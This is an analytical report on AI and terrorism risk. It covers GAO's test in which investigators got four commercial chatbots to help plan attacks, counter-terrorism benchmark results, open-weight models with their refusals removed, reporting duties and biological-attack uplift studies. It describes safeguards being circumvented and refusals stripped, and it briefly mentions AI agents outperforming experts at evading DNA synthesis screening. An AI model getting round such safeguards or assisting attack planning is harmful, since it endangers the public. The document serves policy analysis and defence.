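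GAO's investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander confirmed that a proposed device would detonate, and other experts thought the attacks on the grid would have an effect. GAO called the plans largely viable. For safety reasons, however, it modified some of the checks and left some instructions untested. It also did not assess whether a real attack would succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

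The checks also revealed mistakes. One platform proposed a date when no event was scheduled. Others misplaced roads on a map or overlooked high walls. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". That is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, since only the bomb plans seem to have included exact dates, but he may have meant only the design of the bombs. An attacker could catch most of these mistakes by visiting the site, as GAO did, though someone could notice the attacker on any visit.

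### What the companies disputed

Anthropic objected mainly that GAO never compared the chatbots with anything else. Without a group of investigators using ordinary web searches, the test does not measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

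This reply would be more convincing if GAO had not made a claim about speed. It wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, but that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The gain in speed is a simple difference:

**time saved = time without AI − time with AI**

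GAO measured only the time investigators took with AI, which was at most 12 hours. It has not published a measured time for the same work without AI, so the two used here are invented. If the same investigators would have needed three working weeks (120 hours) without AI, then AI saved them at least 108 hours. If experienced investigators could have done the job in two working days (16 hours), AI may have saved them as little as four hours.

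GAO also wrote that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Such ideas might make an unimaginative attacker more dangerous than added speed would, but the test did not measure this effect either.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. If testers like GAO's succeeded only 47 per cent of the time, they would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all four tests. GAO's four successes in four tests are therefore good evidence against safeguards nearly always stopping a determined tester, but they are compatible with safeguards that hold about half the time. A single success on one platform is almost no evidence of how often that platform's safeguards fail.

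OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. This problem seems at least as serious as the small number of trials. The investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience, and a real novice would not have that experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information somebody could use in an attack.

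OpenAI also reviewed 325 of the responses and judged that three, less than 1 per cent, fell short of its policies. Walsh described a similar discussion with a company he did not name. A third of the answers to more than 300 prompts were harmless, a third were refusals, and the rest steered the user towards something safer. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," he said. He has a point, since an attacker can ignore 322 useless answers if the other three contain what the plan needs.

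OpenAI gave the same requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had produced those three answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The test was also fairly easy, because GAO's investigators had tailored their requests to get past an older model, and an attacker facing Astra would try something else.

The other companies likewise said their safeguards had improved. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, added that it moderates accounts by risk, and that the paid American accounts GAO used count as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's result may therefore not apply to a free account abroad. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could extract harmful content from an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

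One platform suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or technical errors.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, includes a comparison with web search. The organisation's director describes the first run in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. It sent each request as English text, without follow-up questions or a second attempt after a refusal. It also varied whether the user gave an openly harmful purpose, a harmless one or none.

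The team graded nearly 2,500 responses. To estimate uplift, it used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in about the same time, and graded how much more the model's answer provided. The table combines Hadley's figures with those in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

| Measure in the July 2026 pilot | Result |
|---|---|
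| Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Responses that opened with a refusal, then gave the full content anyway | 15% |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | About 80% |
| Refusals of requests about some less prominent weapons | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmless purpose | 42% |
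| Compliance by two models whose refusals somebody had removed | 89% and 100% |

The difference in how the models responded to questions about explosives and other weapons suggests that developers trained them to refuse the questions they expected. The models also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and about planning with AI agents. Former Boko Haram members said they had used chatbots for this kind of routine work, including advice on surveillance, so a model that refuses every question about bombs could still be useful to such a group.

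The average for all 27 models should be read with care, because 23 of them were open-weight and most are not well known. The two models without refusals do not explain the poor result, since leaving them out would raise the rate of full refusals only from 57 to about 61 per cent, if each model received the same number of requests. But the most widely used models did better than the average. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* gives safety scores out of 100 of 98 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok. These scores are not a fair ranking, because the testers used a more advanced, paid version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the others.

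The most permissive model available matters more to an attacker than the average one. Boko Haram's units, for example, switched among six companies' products.

On uplift, Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave answers that were both accurate and practical. This is better evidence than GAO's on the dispute with Anthropic, but it compares texts rather than what people can do with them. If the automated searches missed something that a patient person would have found, the benchmark overstates uplift. A reader may also be unable to use a correct answer. Only a trial with human participants could test whether people can use the answers, and researchers have run one in biology.

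Hadley thinks people who make the usual argument about web search have a single decisive disclosure in mind. He argues that for someone radicalising alone, small corrections and encouragement add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, but his benchmark tested each question only once, so it could not measure this effect. He also cites his organisation's count of more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes the bombing in Delhi in November 2025, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The links to deaths do not show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

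### The second edition and its pass mark

A larger edition followed on 9 October 2026. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, Tech Against Terrorism ranked 134 models on 627 requests, and only two passed, both from Anthropic. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) calls these passes provisional. Eighty-one models gave at least one complete answer, and another 51 gave useful advice.

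The pass mark is extremely strict. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100, or if it gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The chance of at least one such answer rises quickly with the number of requests:

**chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Here *f* is the share of requests that the model answers completely and *n* is the number of requests. If a model answers one harmful request in 500, it has a 45 per cent chance of failing a test of 300 requests on mass-casualty subjects, while an attacker who asks 20 questions has about a 4 per cent chance of getting a complete answer. The strict standard therefore makes sense for an organised group that can ask hundreds of questions, as Boko Haram's units could. It is less informative about an impulsive person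 who asks a few questions and gives up, and it puts a model that answered one request in the same category as one that answers nearly everything. The formula also treats requests as independent, but a model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse similar ones.

The user's stated purpose again affected the results. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for those who gave an innocent reason. These rates are lower than in the pilot, but the models and questions had changed, so the drop is not evidence that safeguards improved.

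### Models with their refusals removed

The worst results in both editions came from open-weight models that someone had altered to stop them from refusing requests. All 13 of these models in the second edition failed. One small model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 97 out of 100 before the change to about 3 afterwards, according to Yeni Safak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*. A good score for the original model is therefore almost no guide to what a determined user could do with a copy.

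Hadley cites research that reduced the refusal rate of a fairly large open-weight model to about 1 per cent for less than $200. Within days of the release of other large models, people have altered them to refuse less. Reducing refusals can make a model less capable, however, and is harder in larger models. The largest models also need hardware that few individuals own, but a company in a permissive country could run an altered copy and sell access to it.

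In April 2026, before either edition came out, US Department of Homeland Security researchers showed members of Congress what models could produce with their safeguards disabled, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026).

There is much less evidence that terrorists use these models. The second edition found one chatbot that a self-described Nazi had made from an altered model and sold to the public, but it found no terrorist groups using the tested models. A group that runs a model on its own computer leaves no records with any company, so evidence would be lacking even if terrorists were using them. Still, Boko Haram's members mostly used ordinary commercial accounts, apparently because these were good enough.

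Hadley accepts most of the sceptics' case that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but he thinks this preference favours AI. A private model without refusals has all these qualities, and no company can monitor it or close the account. This is a better answer to the argument that terrorists are too conservative to use AI than to the argument that AI adds little. Even without refusals, a model's usefulness is limited by the information it contains, and the small models that run on a laptop contain less than larger ones.

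He also told CBS News that loss of control has "already happened", because so many open models are broken. This stretches the term, since only half of the usual definition is met. The developer of an altered model can no longer correct or stop it, but the person running it can. The model does what that person wants, so the harm is misuse. The remedies also differ. Switching off a rogue AI may end the danger, but other copies of an open-weight model keep running after one is switched off.

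### What the tests can show about real attackers

GAO's test included further attempts after a refusal, as a patient attacker might make, while the benchmark's pilot was limited to single requests, more like the approach of a clumsy attacker.

| Question about a real attack | GAO | Tech Against Terrorism pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Did testers persist after a refusal? | Yes | No |
| Did they compare the answers with web search? | No | Yes, using automated searches |
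| Did they try enough cases for statistics? | No, one test per platform | Yes for overall averages, with one response per request |
| Did they check the information in the real world? | Yes, partly | No, they graded the answers |
| Did they include buying materials, rehearsing or avoiding the police? | No | No |

Hadley says that every figure in the pilot is a lower bound, which is reasonable for persistent users, who would get more out of the models. But the figures are not a lower bound on attacks, because many people who get a dangerous answer would fail at a later stage or never try. Many plots collapse at the stage in the last row of the table, which neither test covers.

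A third test more closely simulated an inexperienced user. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and eight of ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. The testers again did not measure what a boy could have done with the chatbots' responses.

The tests are strong evidence that commercial safeguards do not reliably keep attack-planning information from people who want it. They are much weaker evidence that more people will die as a result, and no evidence that AI systems are turning against people. Walsh told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us", but AI making it easier for people to harm one another.

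### Voluntary testing before release

GAO made no recommendations because it was examining private products, not a government agency. The main American policy already in place is voluntary testing. An executive order on 2 June 2026 required agencies to adopt a voluntary framework by 1 August for reviewing models before release, and to develop classified tests of the models' cyberattack abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, also has agreements with the major developers to test models before release. The Commerce Department announced one set of these agreements on 5 May, under which Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models early. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the department removed the details from its website within a week and did not immediately explain why.

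In December 2026 the system was still voluntary, as was the White House accord that six companies had signed in September. A company can therefore decline to take part, and the public can't see the test results. GAO had earlier noted that developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over preventing malicious use, which is a reason to doubt that they will volunteer for a test that could delay a product.

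A larger gap is in the subjects tested. According to Hadley, the agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A model could pass all of those tests and still help plan a bombing or a physical attack on the electricity grid, the two scenarios GAO used. GNET criticizes companies' own frameworks for the same gap. One argument for the current focus is that a biological or large cyber attack might kill far more people, and that government scientists have secret knowledge of those subjects that companies lack. But ordinary attacks are the ones terrorists carry out, and testing for them doesn't require a secret laboratory.

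The framework also reportedly excludes open-weight models. Hadley considers this backwards because a government can ask a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. His reasoning implies that open-weight models need more testing before release than closed ones.

Governments can test such models if they get access in time. American and British testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 23 July, four days before the company was due to publish the weights, but they had no power to delay the release. In a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. The testers examined the version that Moonshot ran itself, so the assessment does not show what an altered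 copy could do.

### Hassan's hearings and the House bill

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who requested the GAO test, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and says one of its first hearings will be on AI risks. She has called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports of illegal activity to the police. FedScoop reports that she is also considering a legal requirement for more rigorous safety testing. As of December 2026, these plans placed no legal requirements on companies.

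A mandatory test would close the gap that voluntary testing leaves, but somebody would have to set the pass mark. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to withhold any new model that fails a common test. If Congress had adopted the organisation's definition of failure, 60 per cent of the 134 models in the second edition could not have been released. If it had required a pass, only two could have been. A strict mark could remove useful products because of rare mistakes, while a lenient one would change little. American law would also do little to stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights abroad.

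A more defensible version might require developers to run an independent test and publish the results, without setting a pass mark at first. Schools, companies and public bodies could then choose safer models, as Tech Against Terrorism also recommends. This would not stop terrorists from choosing the least safe model, and a public ranking might help them find it.

The House bill on this subject, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, is more modest. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorists use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content. The bill had not become law as of December 2026, and it will lapse if that doesn't change before the current Congress ends in early January. Some members have also sought this information without a new law. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee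 (2026), Representative August Pfluger wrote to GAO in March about terrorist use of generative AI and of AI agents, which he thinks could amplify propaganda and recruitment by planning and adapting on their own.

Part of the problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how often extremists ask chatbots for help or how often they get it. An annual assessment could begin to answer this if the department obtained records from companies, but that would raise the question of how much of users' private conversations it should see. The assessment would not itself stop anyone from planning an attack, and it could be out of date on publication because the field changes every few months.

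### Duties to report suspected plots

A company that notices a user planning an attack can close the account, but the user may open another one elsewhere. Hassan's proposal that companies report such users to the police is meant to address this. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a case in which an attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a shooting. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police about the threat, but the company did not do so.

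A legal duty would partly remove that decision from the company's control. Congress had not enacted Hassan's proposal by December 2026. Its value depends first on whether companies notice that users are planning attacks. In GAO's test, the one suspension came after the investigators had obtained their plan, so a report prompted by it would probably have been late as well.

Privacy is the main objection to requiring companies to report users to the police. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, write crime novels and research terrorism for work, and very few of them are dangerous. A company that could be punished for missing a plot but not for reporting an innocent user would report too many people. In an invented example, a company flags 10,000 users a year, ten of whom are plotting attacks. If it reports them all, the police have to examine 1,000 people for every real plotter. If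 trained staff first narrow the list to 100 people, including nine of the ten plotters, the police examine about 11 people for each plotter but miss one. This suggests that the law should set a high threshold for reporting, such as a specific target or stated preparations, and protect companies that make an honest mistake, whether they miss a plot or report an innocent user.

Even a well-designed duty could push the most careful attackers towards open-weight models, where no company can read their conversations. The duty would probably work best against people who act alone and take few precautions, and intelligence about known groups tends to miss these people.

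### Controls where people download open models

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, Tech Against Terrorism wants to intervene where people find and run altered copies. Websites and app stores would keep copies that fail an independent test out of their search results and recommendations, and people would have to verify their identity to get those copies. Companies that rent out computing power to run models would check customers who use altered models on a large scale. Before release, developers would try to remove their own model's refusals and publish the results. Hadley was not aware of any developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release. He says he does not want a ban on open models.

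These remained proposals in December 2026. The platforms set their own rules, and Hugging Face says it regularly moderates content that breaks its policies. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored models. The count shows that altered models are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous. Many may be copies of one another or meant for harmless uses, such as adult fiction.

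Hugging Face warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. In July it needed an open-weight model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which supports that concern. Security researchers may have good reasons to use a model that answers dangerous questions. Hadley lists other benefits of open models, including lower costs, privacy, and independence for countries that will never build a leading model.

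Controls on distribution can also be evaded, because anyone who has downloaded a model can pass on copies through channels that no platform moderates. A terrorist group with foreign trainers would probably still obtain an altered model, much as Boko Haram obtained paid accounts, but a curious teenager who relies on an ordinary search might not. Identity checks would therefore deter casual users most. They would also create a record of lawful researchers that somebody could leak or misuse.

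*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes acting earlier, with tiers that tie a developer's freedom to publish weights to the model's risks and demonstrated safety. Less capable models could remain fully open, while developers would restrict or withhold those that pose a credible threat of misuse. This would preserve most of the value of open models, since most of them are not powerful enough to worry about. But it needs a reliable way to assign models to tiers. Testing only the version with its refusals intact, for example, would have placed Llama 3.1 8B among the safest models.

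## The risk of a biological attack by a small group

A small group could use a contagious virus to kill far more people than its resources would otherwise allow, because those infected would infect others. Estimates of the worst harm that AI could help a non-state actor do depend heavily on this possibility, although no terrorist group has ever caused a pandemic. In the largest public laboratory trial so far, chatbots from mid-2025 did not help novices complete the relevant work. Newer models give better advice, so this result may already be out of date.

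### Why contagion matters so much

The size of a bomb limits how many people it can kill. An infectious disease can grow long after the attackers have run out of money or gone to prison. A simple model of its growth is:

**new cases in round k = N × Rᵏ**

Here *N* is the number of people the attackers infect directly, *R* is the average number of others each infected person infects, and *k* is the number of rounds of infection. If *N* is 20 and *R* is 2, there are about 21 million new cases in the twentieth round alone. If *R* is 0.8, the outbreak dies out after about 100 cases in total. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. Even so, the attackers' resources mostly affect *N*, which affects the size of an outbreak much less than *R* does.

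The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, used a fictional scenario at the Munich Security Conference to show how severe such an attack could be. Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea. Cum transformă inteligența artificială viitorul războaielor*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Telegraph, describes the scenario, in which a small dissident group uses AI to make a virus more dangerous. The virus infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. The researchers behind the scenario called it very plausible, but they chose the death toll themselves, so that figure is not a forecast.

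Even a very unlikely attack can account for most of the expected deaths in an estimate if it would kill enough people. Suppose an attack that would kill ten million people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, as many as from 500 bombings that kill 20 people each. If the chance is instead one in 100,000, the expected toll is only 100 deaths a year. Nobody has a good way of telling which probability is closer to the truth.

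The historical record is a reason for caution about high estimates. In October 2001, somebody sent letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so infections were limited to people exposed to the letters. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* summarizes the CTC Sentinel article's wider argument that terrorists after 2001 experimented only with crude weapons that killed few people, while exaggerated fear of such weapons helped take the United States to war in Iraq.

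The article nevertheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will let well-educated terrorists create pathogens. It takes this warning more seriously than the last one partly because leaders of the AI industry, not politicians, are making it. That is weaker support than it seems, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which can benefit the company selling it.

### From intention to harm

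An attack has to get through several stages, and failure at any of the early ones ends it. The table keeps to broad categories.

| Stage | What it mainly depends on | What AI could plausibly add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | Information | A lot, because planning is mostly reading and writing |
| Getting materials and a place to work | Money, access to suppliers, avoiding notice | Some advice, but no goods |
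| Laboratory work | Hands-on skill, with some information | Instructions and help with mistakes |
| Release | Planning and luck | Some advice |
| Spread | The disease, the public response and luck | Very little |

Biologists call the skill in the third row tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A novice can read a description of healthy cells and still fail to recognise them.

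TIME describes a briefing at which an expert named Casagrande showed government officials a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic "if properly assembled". A chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration was good evidence about the first two rows of the table but no evidence about the third, because Casagrande did not assemble anything in front of the officials, and a novice might well be unable to.

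### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the third row directly. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease. They gave participants goals but no instructions.

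The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

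After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison the researchers had planned in advance.

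An attacker would need to succeed at several tasks in a row. Small gains at each task could compound, but by less than if the tasks were independent, because somebody who is good at one is probably good at the next. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Using a model that allows for differences in skill, the researchers estimated that AI would make success at the core sequence only about 1.3 times as likely.

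The trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists in two months. Of the 77 people who had AI, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, 73 failed. They also didn't have to buy materials or set up the laboratory, which a real group would have to do in secret.

The trial's finding of no significant difference is weak evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was therefore likely to find no significant difference even if AI helped a good deal.

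The participants also differed from a determined group in ways that could make the estimate too low. They could study only during the sessions, they could not ask one another for help, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Boko Haram's units, by contrast, had trainers and shared what they learned. Someone with a biology degree might also gain more from AI than a novice, because they could recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

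### What newer models change

The null result could reflect either the novices' lack of practical skill or bad advice from the chatbots. Better chatbots may not do much to make up for a lack of skill, but the next generation could give better advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, provides evidence for the second explanation. It analysed participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to use. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in the DNA task, where the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

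Both explanations are probably partly true. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see somebody do the work, a need that improved written advice would not meet.

Other tests of newer models have had mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts at tasks that combine biology and software. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which completed a real procedure. Robots could matter a great deal because they replace the manual skill that novices lack, although a group would first have to get access to one.

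*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment when given records from 20 real research projects. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. A struggling novice would need help with this kind of judgement but, unlike an expert, probably could not supply such a hint.

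The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a later trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. That conclusion is stronger than the design supports, because the sample was small and included one extreme result, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and both groups used AI, so comparing them cannot show how much either model added to a web search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

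A repeat of the 2025 trial with current models would probably find a larger effect, but the available evidence is not good enough to estimate how much larger. Anthropic has acknowledged that its best systems could significantly help people seeking biological or chemical weapons, according to Adevărul. This is a developer's judgement about its own models, and it does not show whether a novice could use the help.

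### A worked example

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the success rate and the severity. The rate of attempts can be split further:

**successful attacks a year = people able to try × share willing to try × chance of success**

All the numbers in the table are invented. "Able to try" means having enough knowledge to make a serious attempt, and one person in 100,000 is willing to do so in any year.

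| Invented case | People able to try | Attempts a year | Average chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20,000 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.004 |
| AI gives the same people better advice | 20,000 | 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.0056 |
| AI also lets 180,000 less skilled people try | 200,000 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.0146 |
| As above, but suppliers stop three in four attempts | 200,000 | 2 | 0.18% | 0.0037 |

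In the second row, AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, the factor from the trial, and the expected gap between successful attacks falls from 250 years to about 180. In the third, newcomers succeed only once in 200 attempts, but they are so numerous that the gap falls to about 70 years. The overall risk has more than tripled, even though the average attempt is less likely to succeed. Controls on materials then bring the risk slightly below its starting level, although they don't reduce what attackers know.

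AI mainly changes how many people can attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed. Kempkey and colleagues likewise judge that AI-assisted planning will probably increase the number of attempted and successful attacks, while physical obstacles limit any increase in severity. They add that the effect could be significantly larger than they assess, particularly for biological attacks.

AI affects willingness less directly, though a chatbot that encouraged an angry person might increase it slightly. But a contagious disease could kill the attackers' own families and supporters, which would deter most groups with a cause to advance. Terrorists also tend to prefer cheap, reliable technology, as a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel noted, and a biological weapon is neither. If only one person in a million were willing to try, every result in the table would be a tenth as large.

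Much of the disagreement about this risk is therefore about motive, which no laboratory trial can measure. People who worry most about biological attacks tend to imagine an apocalyptic sect or a lone scientist with a grievance, since neither needs surviving supporters. The gradual change that CSIS expects is more plausible for groups that want to win something. The opinion article in Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about equally important. That seems sensible for a company's daily monitoring, since most of the users it catches will be considering conventional weapons. But a government should not necessarily divide its spending equally, because it could recover from a bombing much more easily than from a pandemic.

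### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

RAND ran its Viral Uplift exercise ten times to examine how the US government should respond once an AI-generated virus exists (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an accidental release of the virus causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state actors race to obtain similar weapons.

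Participants' recommendations consistently depended on how they answered a few basic questions. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. In the worked example, a force multiplier raises the chance of success for people who could already try (second row), while a game changer adds many new people who could try (third row). A government that believed AI was a force multiplier could concentrate on watching a fairly small number of trained people, but that approach would fail if AI had made the number of people who could try ten times larger.

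Participants also had to weigh restricting AI models against targeting particular groups, and security against scientific and commercial progress, and to consider what would justify escalation. That last question is especially hard after an accidental release, because the people responsible may not know they caused it. Retaliating against a state for a laboratory leak might also give other states a reason to hide their own leaks.

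Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. They probably favored this because it would help however the other questions are resolved, and would also help against natural diseases. They also wanted to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. The report proposes playbooks for using these defensive tools, so that officials would not have to settle basic questions during a pandemic.

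The exercise shows what officials might disagree about, but it provides no evidence that AI could produce the virus, because RAND wrote the virus and its accidental release into the script.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and work backwards to the causes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, does this for the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack in which AI helps the attackers. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

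Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained the findings in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is low compared with the toll of a pandemic, and a cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

Casper thinks a developer's most important choice is how much usefulness to give up for safety. A model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with a harmful experiment too, so a developer can't maximize both usefulness and safety. A developer could leave hazardous research out of the training data, train the model thoroughly to refuse, monitor whole conversations, and watch for users who keep asking about biological hazards. Casper thinks a closed model with all these safeguards is very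 secure, though not perfectly. He expects most of the danger to come from closed models whose developers skip some of them, and from open-weight models, which are hard to safeguard at all.

GAO's success against four leading closed models suggests that he may be too confident about ordinary attacks, though developers probably have stronger safeguards for biology. Leaving out hazardous research would also make the model less useful to the scientists who develop vaccines.

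Casper's main expectations could be checked as follows. The tests in the last two columns are not his.

| Expectation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Great harm would come through a biological, chemical or cyber attack | The first major AI-enabled attack is one of these | A bombing planned with AI kills more than 50 people first |
| The attackers will use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Their records show which model helped, and earlier tests had found its safeguards weak | They got the help from a closed model that earlier tests had rated as strong |
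| By about Christmas 2026, an open-weight model could match mid-2026 leaders at cyberattacks | Independent testers find similar results | The best open-weight model is still clearly behind |

The second expectation would be nearly impossible to disprove if people judged the safeguards only after an attack, because any model that had helped would look poorly safeguarded. Someone would have to rate the leading models' safeguards beforehand. Even then, if the attackers ran a model privately, investigators might never learn which one it was.

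Casper is less precise about timing. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but a risk can be real even if nothing happens in that time. He is also less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there has been less open research on them. He cites a case in India in which people consulted models about poisons such as ricin as one sign that some ability exists. Ricin is not contagious, so the case has little bearing on a pandemic.

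In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 70 per cent. These figures cover accidents as well as attacks and are not specific to biology. Juelich notes, in an article republished by Homeland Security News Wire, that known terrorist uses of AI have not been catastrophic so far.

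### Defences and their gaps

A group that wanted to make a virus might need to order DNA from a commercial supplier. Under DNA synthesis screening, the supplier checks whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening lowers the chance of success whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook, which is why it had such a large effect in the worked example.

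According to the Belfer Center, current American frameworks have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. This is the main gap, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Voluntary screening by most of the industry therefore protects much less than the participation rate suggests. A 2026 open letter cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) calls for mandatory screening and record keeping. The records would also help investigators attribute an attack by tracing who had bought the material. But an American law would not necessarily cover suppliers abroad.

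AI could also help attackers evade the checks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert in a test of evading synthesis screening. Suppliers will therefore have to keep updating their screening methods and examine customers as well as orders. Checking a customer's paperwork would not be enough, because the attackers in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenario operate through a company with all the necessary permits.

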